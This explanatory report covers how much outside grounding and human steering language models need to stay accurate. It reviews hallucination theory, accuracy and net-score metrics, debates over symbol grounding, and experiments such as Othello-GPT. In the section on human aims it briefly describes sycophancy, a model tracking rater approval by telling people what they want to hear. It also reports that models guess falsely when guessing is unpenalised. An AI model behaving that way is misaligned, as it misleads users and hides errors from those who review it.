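# How much external grounding and steering language models need to keep their outputs accurate

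## What accuracy, grounding and steering mean

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce more text. These models run chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents, write software and draft legal papers. Much of their output is correct, but some of it is false or unsupported and still reads as fact. Researchers call this error a hallucination. The most accurate model in October 2026 answered 68% of the questions correctly on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of specialist knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

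Supplied grounding and human steering can reduce a language model's errors. Supplied grounding is information that the model receives when it answers, such as documents, search results, a calculator's output or an image. Human steering is direction that people give during training, in the instructions for a task, or by checking the result. Both take time and money, and both would be harder to justify if models needed them less each year. Researchers disagree about whether that is happening, partly because they use "accuracy" and "grounding" to mean several different things.

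### How a model produces an answer

Training starts with text cut into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). The training software compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the right token more probable in that context. Developers repeat this over hundreds of billions of words in a stage called pretraining.

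Answering a question uses the same machinery. The question goes in as text, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Here p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second word given the first. Every term in the product depends only on text. Unless someone adds a step that checks a register or takes a measurement, the world can affect the answer only through what people wrote before training ended and what the user types.

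The training text also isn't labelled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, compares the situation to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it is given millions of labelled pictures. But it can't learn to tell an animal's birthday, however many pictures it sees, because nothing in a picture determines the date. Models rarely misspell because spelling, like the difference between cats and dogs, follows patterns they can learn, but they can't infer one-off facts from patterns in the same way.

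In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind that post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) tried the birthday case on DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025. They asked the model for the lead author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The same paper puts the point mathematically. Imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test, if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The authors prove that

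generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off at the threshold. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates, and pretraining itself tends to push δ towards zero. A pretrained model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones must therefore generate false ones, even if every sentence it learned from was true. For facts that follow no pattern, the minimum error rate is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. (The share of one-off facts serves, by a method of Alan Turing's, as an estimate of how many facts of the same kind the text leaves out.)

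This result applies to models straight out of pretraining, and it does not mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never state a falsehood if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise output "I don't know". However, such a program could not do most of what people want from a language model.

### Two meanings of "grounding"

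Philosophers use "grounding" for a problem about meaning. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, which is how words or internal states come to be about things in the world. He illustrated it with a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to other entries, so the learner never finds out what any word refers to. *Grounding for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Harnad's description of any meaning in such a system as "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

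Whether language models share the learner's predicament is an open question. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some can escape it, particularly those trained further on human feedback. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that models go around the problem without solving it. On this account, the people who wrote the encyclopedia entry on Paris had visited the city or read others who had, and the model draws on their sentences without sharing their connection to the place.

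Engineers use "grounding" in a more modest sense, to mean tying an answer to a source of correct and current information. *Grounding for Artificial Intelligence* calls this source grounding, and this report calls it supplied grounding. In cognitive science, grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they understand each other. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, found that language researchers had mostly dropped this sense and used the word for any linking of text to data.

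A system can be grounded in the engineering sense without being grounded in the philosophical sense, or the reverse. A weather assistant that copies today's temperature from an accurate database gives the right figure whether or not the word "temperature" means anything to it. If the database is wrong, the answer is wrong too. Chandu and colleagues use a weather report as their example of a set-up in which everyone assumes the data is accurate. Solving the symbol grounding problem would not remove the need for the database, because even people, whose words are about the world on any theory, have to look at a thermometer to know the temperature.

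### Where help can enter

Help can reach a model at six points, from before it exists in usable form to after it has finished a task.

1. Training data. Developers choose the text. Errors in it can resurface in answers, and a fact that is missing from it has to come from somewhere else.
2. Training feedback. After pretraining, people compare or rate sample answers, and developers adjust the model towards the ones that people preferred. Kalai and colleagues credit this stage with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.
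3. Instructions. The user or the company running the service tells the model what to do, in what form, and how sure to be before answering.
4. Sources and tools. Software places documents or search results in the model's input, or lets the model run a calculation or a piece of code.
5. Correction during the work. A person answers a clarifying question, stops the model or redirects it. An act of stopping, correcting or redirecting is an intervention.
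6. Review afterwards. Someone reads the result, chooses among drafts or sends it back before anyone relies on it.

Supplied grounding means sources and tools, and human steering means feedback, instructions, correction and review. Strictly, training data is neither, though people wrote most of it. Some kinds of help also work as an outside check, which is a signal about correctness that does not come from the model's own judgement. Examples include running a program's tests and having an expert review the output.

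In a closed-book test, the model answers from stored knowledge only, while in an open-book test it has sources or search. Even a closed-book score reflects the feedback the model got in training, and it can change greatly with the instructions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. When the instructions didn't mention scoring, the model got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the remaining 63.2%. When told that wrong answers would carry no penalty, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and left only 1.5% unanswered, although its stored knowledge was the same in both runs. The same statement barely changed the results for o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, because it was already answering nearly every question. Any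 claim about what a model does "unaided" should therefore include the instructions it was given.

### Three kinds of accuracy

An answer may be true of the world, faithful to a source the model received, or correct for the task. These are separate requirements, but they are easy to confuse because they often coincide.

Suppose a boiler manual from 2019 calls for a service every two years, and the manufacturer has since shortened the interval to one. A user pastes in the manual and asks how often the boiler needs servicing. The answer "every two years" is faithful to the manual but out of date. A model that correctly answered "every year" would contradict the only document it was given, and a reviewer who checked the answer against the manual would mark it as a hallucination. Which answer is correct for the task depends on whether the user wants a summary of the manual or needs to know how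 often to service the boiler to keep it safe.

Kalai and colleagues also distinguish errors that contradict the user's prompt from errors that contradict the training data or outside reality. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The question contained everything needed for the right answer, which is one, so extra documents would not have helped. The likely cause is that the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as single letters. Another DeepSeek model that spelled the word out step by step counted correctly.

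An answer can be true and still not be fully correct for the task. One question in the original AA-Omniscience test asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, and the graders treat "25" as only partly correct because, although it is true as a rounded figure, it is less precise than the question requires. Work can also meet a task's criteria and still contain false claims. In Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, legal work can satisfy every grading criterion and still earn no credit because it contains a material hallucination when checked against the case documents. An earlier form of grading, based only on the criteria, would have passed it.

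How much harm a wrong attempt does also depends on the task. When it launched AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a model should never make up facts, but that in programming an attempt that might not work can still be useful. The point about programming seems right as long as someone runs the code before relying on it.

### Putting numbers on accuracy

For factual questions, this report uses the definitions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) from here on. Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. Abstention is declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the combined number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers, expressed as a percentage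 of the number of questions. It ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question scores 0.

A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines 30 has an accuracy of 60%. Its hallucination rate is 25%, because it gives wrong answers to 10 of the 40 questions it does not get right. Its net score is 60 − 10 = 50. A second model that gets 70 right, gets 28 wrong and declines 2 has a higher accuracy, 70%, but a lower net score, 70 − 28 = 42.

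| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 25% | 50 |
| Model B (invented) | 70 | 28 | 2 | 70% | 93% | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0% | 25% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini on SimpleQA | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6% | 97% | −56.2 |

The lower two rows apply these formulas to the counts that Kalai and colleagues reported in 2026 for the runs without scoring instructions. Ranked by accuracy alone, o4-mini would come first, although more than three-quarters of its responses were false. Inviting GPT-5-mini to guess raised its accuracy by almost six points but lowered its net score from −4.8 to −54.9. Among the newer systems on the current AA-Omniscience, the most accurate model also does not have the highest net score.

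In a net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which is often a doubtful choice of weights. Some errors do more harm than others, and Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. If a wrong answer loses L points and a right one earns 1, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 3, Model A scores 30 and Model B scores −14. With a penalty of 9, even Model A falls to −30, and a user would do better with no answers. Model B scores higher than Model A only if the penalty is below about 0.56.

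The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, not how often a user should expect a falsehood. A model that answers 95 questions correctly and 5 incorrectly, and declines none, has a hallucination rate of 100% even though 95% of its answers are correct. Publications also define hallucination rate and accuracy differently. Kalai and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, which would give Model A a hallucination rate of 10% instead of 25%. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a correct abstention as an accurate response, so if Model A was right to decline all 30 of its unanswered questions, its accuracy would be 90%. Comparing figures from different tests therefore requires checking how each test defines its terms.

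Calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, is another separate property. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. That is useful to know, but a model that got every question wrong would still be perfectly calibrated if it reported 0% confidence each time.

These distinctions matter when someone proposes to take help away. Suppose a firm switches off Model A's access to search, and its right answers drop from 60 to 45 out of 100. If the missing 15 become abstentions, users lose some convenience but false statements stay at 10. If they become wrong answers, false statements rise from 10 to 25. Accuracy is 45% in both cases. A decision to withdraw a given kind of help must therefore depend on how much it would raise the error rate (the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly) on each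 task, and on how much harm each error would do.

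## Four views on how much outside help models need

Researchers who disagree about how much outside help models need often start from different questions. Some ask whether text can connect a program to the world at all, and think that text is not enough. Their main opponents look at what the patterns in text reveal, and think that text carries enough. A third group looks at how errors get caught, and thinks outside checks stay necessary whatever a model has learned. A fourth looks at which decisions people will keep for themselves, and expects human help to move from facts to aims. Some of these views are compatible, and a person could hold both the third and the fourth.

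### Text is not enough

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) proposed a way out for his dictionary learner, who is often taken to be stuck for good. He described a hybrid system in which the names of basic categories rest on sensory representations. A learner who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can then pick up "zebra" from a description. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, Harnad aimed his problem only at programs that manipulate symbols by rule. The philosopher John Searle had aimed his earlier Chinese Room argument at neural networks as well. In Harnad's system, neural networks would link names to the senses, which a network trained only on text never does.

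Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent, or what someone uses the expression to get across. If e is "Open the window!", for example, i concerns an actual window. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A model trained to predict text is given many expressions but no intents, so on this account it has nothing to learn the pairing from.

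Their best-known illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it learns to predict B's replies from the patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and poses as B. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it went, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help her because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

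Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" That result is now only of historical interest. A sensible answer from a newer model wouldn't refute their argument, since people have written plenty of advice about bears. In a harder version of the test, the right answer would depend on something on A's island that nobody has ever described.

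In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never shown what any program does when it runs. They say that asking it to execute a program would be unfair, and that this is their point, because the training data lacks what the task requires. They argue that more code wouldn't help, and neither would more English, because people keep forming new intents as their circumstances change. They also cite research finding that children do not pick up a language from television alone.

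The argument applies to few current systems, because it covers only those trained solely to predict strings of text. Chat assistants also learn from human feedback, and many of them from images or from running code. Bender and Koller accept that such data could teach some meaning. Colleagues pointed out to them that GitHub contains unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should give. Bender and Koller called this partial grounding, available to a learner built to recognise the tests. They argue that a learner gains meaning only to the extent that the added data reflects what people intend. That is reasonable, but it makes learning meaning a matter of degree, where the original argument treated it as impossible.

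The argument is also about meaning, and Bender and Koller themselves warn against confusing a speaker's intent with the truth, so it has limited implications for accuracy. It implies that models should do worst when a question requires them to match words to particular things that no text describes.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes a case about quantities of information and largely leaves meaning aside. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in through the eyes about as much data as the text used to train the largest language models, and much of what the child has learned about objects and motion never gets written down. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory input by predicting, in abstract form, what will happen next. Critics answer that bytes are a poor measure, because each second of video mostly repeats the one before.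 LeCun's reply is that a system needs this redundancy in order to learn regularities without labels. (He also argues that errors compound as a model writes, which is a separate point about self-correction.)

### Text carries enough

The field was split on this question even before ChatGPT. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language researchers in a 2022 survey thought that text by itself could give a model some real understanding of language. Those who think so have offered several arguments, which don't all support the same conclusion about accuracy.

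Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. They reject the assumption that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" refers to no object, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. The assumption is hard to defend even for "postage stamp". A country could print stamps on clear glass, or make them larger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. People can see that each would be a stamp, even without having considered these cases before, because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

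Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach such relations because human concepts produced the text, just as one can work out a theory of gravity from records of the moon's movement because gravity caused that movement. They cite Abdou and colleagues (2021), who found that a model trained on text had recovered key parts of the geometry of colour, such as which colours are close to each other. Piantadosi and Hill compare the octopus to a person who doesn't know that water is H₂O. They say it lacks part of the concept of a coconut, what one looks like, but has other parts.

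Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, observes that even theories that build meaning out of inference need some interaction with the world. At some point a person has to see an animal and say "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill largely agree. They treat reference as one aspect of a concept that matters for only some words, and they note that models trained on both images and text match human judgements better. They claim that text gives a model some meaning, but not that text is all it needs.

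Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, instead treat reference as central. If ants crawling over sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they have said nothing. But if Luke, who has read one short and mistaken article, texts the same sentence to a friend, he has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano (Kurt Gödel proved the result). Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantive belief about him is wrong, but his word still refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name traces back to the man. A language model gets its words from the same community, so its input consists of strings with a history, and that history may be enough to connect the words to the world.

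Mandelkern and Linzen add the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. If he learns to write sensibly about Peano, most people would say he is referring to Peano, although he has had no contact with the outside world except through text.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that history alone is not enough. In the account that Mandelkern and Linzen draw on, a person who learns a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on, and models may have no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection and answered that any such intention must be very slight, since small children use names successfully without being able to explain anything about reference. They leave open whether a model can have even a slight intention, and they do not claim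 to have proved that models' words refer.

Luke's sentence is false, which is what matters most for accuracy. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model can refer to Peano and still get everything about him wrong. They acknowledge that models may be totally incompetent about the facts of a subject. Their argument removes one reason for thinking that models must fail, but it gives no reason to expect fewer errors.

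The claim that errors will fall comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). They propose that neural networks with different designs and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. (The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.) They give three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a model has to do, the fewer internal representations will work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions.

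They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. In this world, every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and neither loses any information. Certain models that learn which observations tend to occur close together will represent two observations a and b by vectors f(a) and f(b) such that

f(a) · f(b) ≈ log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

The left side measures how similar the two vectors are. On the right, P(a) is how common a is overall and P(a | b) is how common it is near b, so the ratio is how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Because images and sentences both correspond one-to-one with events, the ratio is the same whether it is computed from images or sentences. An image model and a text model should therefore arrive at the same similarities without sharing data.

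To test this on real models, Huh and colleagues gave Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then measured how much the two kinds of model agreed on each item's nearest neighbours. For example, if a lighthouse's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its ten nearest in a language model have four items in common, its score is 0.4. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. However, the highest agreement was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether that is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

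"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts that if models are converging on an accurate model of reality, and scale drives that convergence, then larger models should hallucinate less. The prediction depends on the training data being a "sufficiently lossless and diverse set of measurements". The view that larger models need less outside help rests mainly on this conditional prediction.

Later work has weakened the evidence for convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity favour large models for reasons that have nothing to do with reality. On some measures, models with longer vectors score higher even when their representations are unrelated. Models with more layers are also more likely to match by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another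 and report the best pair. Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items to break the pairing between the two sets, recomputed the scores each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

After this correction, measures of overall structure largely stopped showing a trend towards convergence. Nearest neighbours still matched, but the distances between them did not. The neighbour measure was less exposed to the problem because the overlap expected by chance for a single pair of layers is only k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of items. With ten neighbours and 1,001 items, that is 1%. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the conclusion that only local structure is shared, but also finds that convergence weakens as the required match becomes more exact. *The Concept of Representation in ML*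 (2026) raises the philosophical concern that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation unless there is a better account of what makes a representation about one thing and not another.

So models probably come to represent the world in partly similar ways, but this is weak support for a forecast about their factual accuracy. A model could place Paris near Lyon, as other models do, and still get Lyon's population wrong. The condition about lossless data also fails for the one-off facts that Kalai and colleagues analysed, since scaling up cannot recover a birthday that the training text never mentions.

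### Outside checks stay necessary

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, a preprint from August 2026, Brett Reynolds of Humber Polytechnic and the University of Toronto accepts for the sake of argument that models' words refer to things in the world. Reynolds concludes that this tells us little about which of their own errors models can catch. Izzy's words may refer to the world, but if the weather changes outside his chamber and nobody types the news on his screen, he cannot find out that yesterday's answer is now wrong. The octopus is in the same position.

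Reynolds's unit of analysis is the "arrangement," his term for the model plus whatever prompts, records, tools, sensors, checkers and reviewers are active for a particular task. He separates inherited correction from live correction within an arrangement.

Inherited correction comes through training. People wrote much of the training text after measuring, editing, replicating and arguing, so a model trained on it benefits from their corrections. The benefit depends on what the writers were correcting for. Propagandists also revise their text, but to please an audience or a party, and a model trained on a large body of propaganda inherits those revisions instead. Inherited correction can be strong when the text records everything relevant, as it did for Othello-GPT, which was trained on the moves of a board game and formed an internal record of the board.

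Live correction requires an existing way for a new discrepancy to change the output. Reynolds gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". The sentence means the same whether it comes from a calibrated instrument, with logs and standards that would expose an error, or from a model that wrote it because such numbers are common in lab reports. The actual amount of lead could have changed the sentence only in the first case.

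Reynolds says that an arrangement has corrective control when it can detect and repair new errors. He gives five conditions, which can be illustrated with a model that drafts a warehouse's daily stock report.

1. Target access. Information about the thing in question reaches the arrangement. Today's count of the shelves comes in.
2. Detectability. The arrangement can register a mismatch against some standard. Software compares the draft with the count.
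3. Independence of the check. The check does not simply repeat the error. The count comes from the shelves, and not from the spreadsheet that misled the model.
4. Attribution. The mismatch is specific enough to act on. The alert identifies the line that is wrong.
5. Uptake. The arrangement can make a change that improves the output, and make it in time. The figure gets corrected before anyone places an order.

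All five conditions must hold along one connected path. Reynolds describes a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports drift to staff who ignore every alert. The first four hold, but because the staff are part of the arrangement, it still has no corrective control.

Independence is the easiest condition to misjudge. A second model's value as a check depends on how often it repeats the first model's error when the first model is wrong, and how often it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Being a separate program isn't enough to make the second model independent, though it can be independent even if both models come from the same developer.

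The distinction also clarifies a common form of training in which developers reward a model for passing software tests or satisfying a proof checker. All five conditions can hold during training. Afterward, the model keeps the benefit as inherited correction but no longer has the tests or proof checker. Reynolds says a model that learned arithmetic this way "still can't tell you whether today's figure is right".

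From this account, he predicts that an aid will help on tasks where it supplies something the task needs and the arrangement lacks, and will do little on other tasks.

| Aid | Where accuracy should improve | Where errors should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling several answers and keeping the one they agree on | Reasoning that lacks consistency | Facts that none of the samples had access to |
| Human ratings during training | Conversational fit, and facts that raters can check | Facts on which raters can judge only how an answer sounds |
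| Retrieval | Recent facts and facts found in records | Tasks needing perception, experiment or intervention |
| Tools and code execution | Calculation, and code revised after failed tests | Wrong tool, stale data, tests that miss the real goal |
| Images, audio and sensor input | Tasks that depend on perception | Calibrated measurement and practical correction |
| Expert review and practical feedback | Work where feedback is quick and competent | Work where review is rare or judges a stand-in for the goal |

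Reynolds proposes a medical test of these predictions, in which some questions ask for recommendations found in guidelines and others depend on a patient's current measurements. Retrieval should help mainly with the guideline questions, and a measuring tool mainly with the patient questions. If retrieval alone improved both sets by similar amounts, that would count against his view. In a second test, he would compare two checkers matched for accuracy and information, one from the same family as the model and one developed separately. The checker whose errors overlap less with the model's should prevent more mistakes.

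A sceptic could say that all this reduces to a simpler rule, that one should give the model the information it needs. Reynolds concedes that this rule predicts the same result in the medical test, but notes that if "information" covers everything useful in the arrangement, including its checks, the rule can fit any result after the fact. He proposes fixing both accounts in advance and testing which better predicts the results of new combinations of aids and tasks. If the simpler one does as well, he says, his own account loses its claim to predict. So far he has tried the comparison only on simulated data, which can show that the analysis works but not that his account is true.

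Even without those experiments, it is hard to dispute that a fact that arises after training cannot change the answer if no part of the arrangement receives it. But not every answer needs a live check. Inherited correction is enough to name the capital of France, and Reynolds accepts that a nearly flawless system in a stable setting would rarely use its capacity for repair. The case for a live check is therefore strongest where facts change often or the model often gets them wrong.

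### Human help moves from facts to aims

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb set out the reasoning behind the fourth view in *Prediction Machines* (2018). They argue that human judgement, meaning working out how much each possible outcome is worth, becomes more valuable as machines make prediction cheaper. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes a related position in *Human Compatible* (2019), arguing that machines should start out uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as their main evidence about it. Both books appeared before chat assistants, and neither forecasts how many factual corrections a language model will need. Applied to language models, their reasoning suggests that people will correct fewer facts but still decide what they want and when a piece of work is finished.

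If a tenant asks for a one-page summary of a 60-page lease, a model could write a page in which every sentence accurately reflects the lease and still leave out the clause on ending the tenancy early. If she is thinking of moving next year, the summary lacks information she needs. The model can't learn her plans from the lease, or from any other document unless she has written them down. Bender and Koller's remark that people keep forming new intents supports this view as much as their own, because last year's training data can't include what someone first wanted this morning.

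But preferences are also facts about people, and a model can learn to predict them. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb acknowledge that a machine may learn to predict a person's judgement from enough examples. Training on human ratings already does something like this. If models predict preferences well enough, people might supply fewer aims as well as fewer facts.

Reynolds's analysis of ratings partly answers the fourth view. What raters approve of is a fact about the raters, and a model can predict it well while its statements about everything else become less accurate. His example is sycophancy, in which a model accurately tracks the wrong target by telling people what they want to hear. Someone has to notice that approval no longer matches the real aim, and a model that predicts only approval gives no sign of the mismatch.

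Sycophancy also raises a problem for the fourth view. A person who decides that work is finished is usually relying on its facts. If the summary misstates the notice period, the tenant can't tell whether it serves her purpose, and thinking harder about her aims won't reveal the error. Leaving the facts to machines is safe only if something other than her approval catches factual errors, so the independent check described in the third view is still needed. Records of who decides what in coding sessions are one way to test the forecast that people will make fewer factual corrections.

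### Where the views part

The four views imply different answers to five questions: what text alone can teach, what models know unaided, what sources add, whether models can correct themselves, and what people add. Only Reynolds states predictions for most of these. Many of the other entries below are inferences from arguments made for different purposes. Harnad, for example, was writing long before anyone connected a language model to a search engine.

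The sharpest disagreement is between the second and third views, over what happens as models grow. The second view predicts that the accuracy gained from sources and reviewers will shrink with each generation, even on hard and obscure questions. The third predicts that the gain will shrink on stable, well-documented facts but persist on recent, local or newly measured ones. The average gain across both kinds of question could fall steadily and seem to favour the second view, even if the gain on recent facts had not changed.

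| Question | Text is not enough | Text carries enough | Outside checks stay necessary | Help moves to aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can text alone teach a model how the world works? | Only in part. Models fail when they must match words to undescribed things. | Largely, given enough varied data. | Yes, where text records everything relevant. Elsewhere, no. | Well enough for most facts, but not for what a particular person wants. |
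| How much do models know unaided? | Much about well-described subjects, little about physical situations. | More with each increase in scale, with fewer hallucinations. | Much about stable facts. Invented quotations and errors about recent events persist. | Enough that factual correction becomes a small part of human work. |
| What do supplied sources add? | Documents add only more text. Images and sensors add more. | Less as models grow, except for events after training. | A lasting gain, but only where the source fits the task. | They take over factual correction from people. |
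| Can models correct their own errors? | Not reliably without contact with the world. | Increasingly, as their internal model of the world improves. | Inconsistencies, yes. Errors about new facts need an independent signal. | Increasingly on facts, but not on whether the result is what someone wanted. |
| What do people add? | The link between words, intentions and things. | Less with each generation. | A check, if they have independent evidence and the power to change the result. | Goals, priorities and the decision that work is finished. |

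## Whether text alone can teach a model how the world works

A model trained only on text could be accurate about the world if it could infer from the text the things it describes. Researchers have studied whether this is possible both mathematically, by asking what a perfect learner could recover, and by experiment. Many of the experiments use tiny worlds, such as a board game or a street grid, because researchers know every fact about these worlds and can check what the model learned. The results depend heavily on what the training text records and on whether a mistake about the world makes the model worse at predicting that text.

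### What a perfect learner could recover

Bender and Koller conceded that unit tests could give a model partial grounding in a programming language. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a learner could gain from unlimited tests. The line "assert x == 3" halts a program unless x equals 3, so programmers mostly write assertions that hold. Someone who knew no Python could see "x = 3" followed by "assert x == 3", along with many similar pairs, and infer that "=" gives a name a value. Ordinary sentences can provide the same kind of evidence, as when "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" indicates that two descriptions refer to one animal.

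In the proof, the learner can ask an oracle, an imaginary source that is always correct, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner must then represent each expression so that a separate program can determine, without further access to the oracle, whether two expressions have the same value in any given context. The oracle gives the learner better information than real text does, because real text contains only the assertions that people happened to write, including false ones.

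The learner succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, a property Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. A language of simple additions has this property, since "2+6" is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals "2+6", and stops at the first match, which is "8". The search for "4+4" stops at the same string, so the learner represents both expressions by that string's position in the list. It can then tell which expressions are equal without ever learning what eight is.

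The learner can fail when values depend on context. Suppose a language has a hidden number M, and its programs test whether a number n is less than M. M may be infinite, in which case the answer is always true. The learner tries n = 5, 80 and 1,000, and the oracle answers "true" each time. M could then be infinite or 1,001, which would give different answers for n = 2,000. However many questions the learner asks, a finite M just above the largest n it has tried would fit every answer so far, so no finite number of questions can show that M is infinite.

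Natural language isn't strongly transparent, because expressions such as "it" and "the cat" refer to different things in different contexts. Merrill and colleagues build an English version of the hidden-number case from sentences such as "There is a number". They expect natural language to be harder than code, if anything, since its meaning also depends on circumstances outside the text. But they stress that they prove nothing about natural languages, and their standard of success allows no errors. The failure also requires that n has no upper limit. If n cannot exceed a million, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a model could learn enough from text to be right nearly all the time.

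The ban on further questions also matters. If a learner that met n = 2,000 could consult the oracle once more, it would have the answer. A language model in a closed-book test is similarly restricted, and a search tool would let it ask the extra question.

### A board that the text never shows

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small model on the board game Othello to find out what a real model recovers from text (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, such as "A4" or "H6", with no rules, colours or board.

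The researchers trained one version of their model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model on games that never opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. It still made errors only 0.02% of the time on ordinary games.

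Next, the researchers looked for a representation of the board inside the model. As Othello-GPT processes a game, each of its eight layers produces a list of 512 numbers, called activations. They trained a separate small network, a probe, to predict from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model. The error rate of a simpler, linear probe never fell below 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that a linear probe works on the same trained model if discs are labelled by whether they belong to the player about to move.

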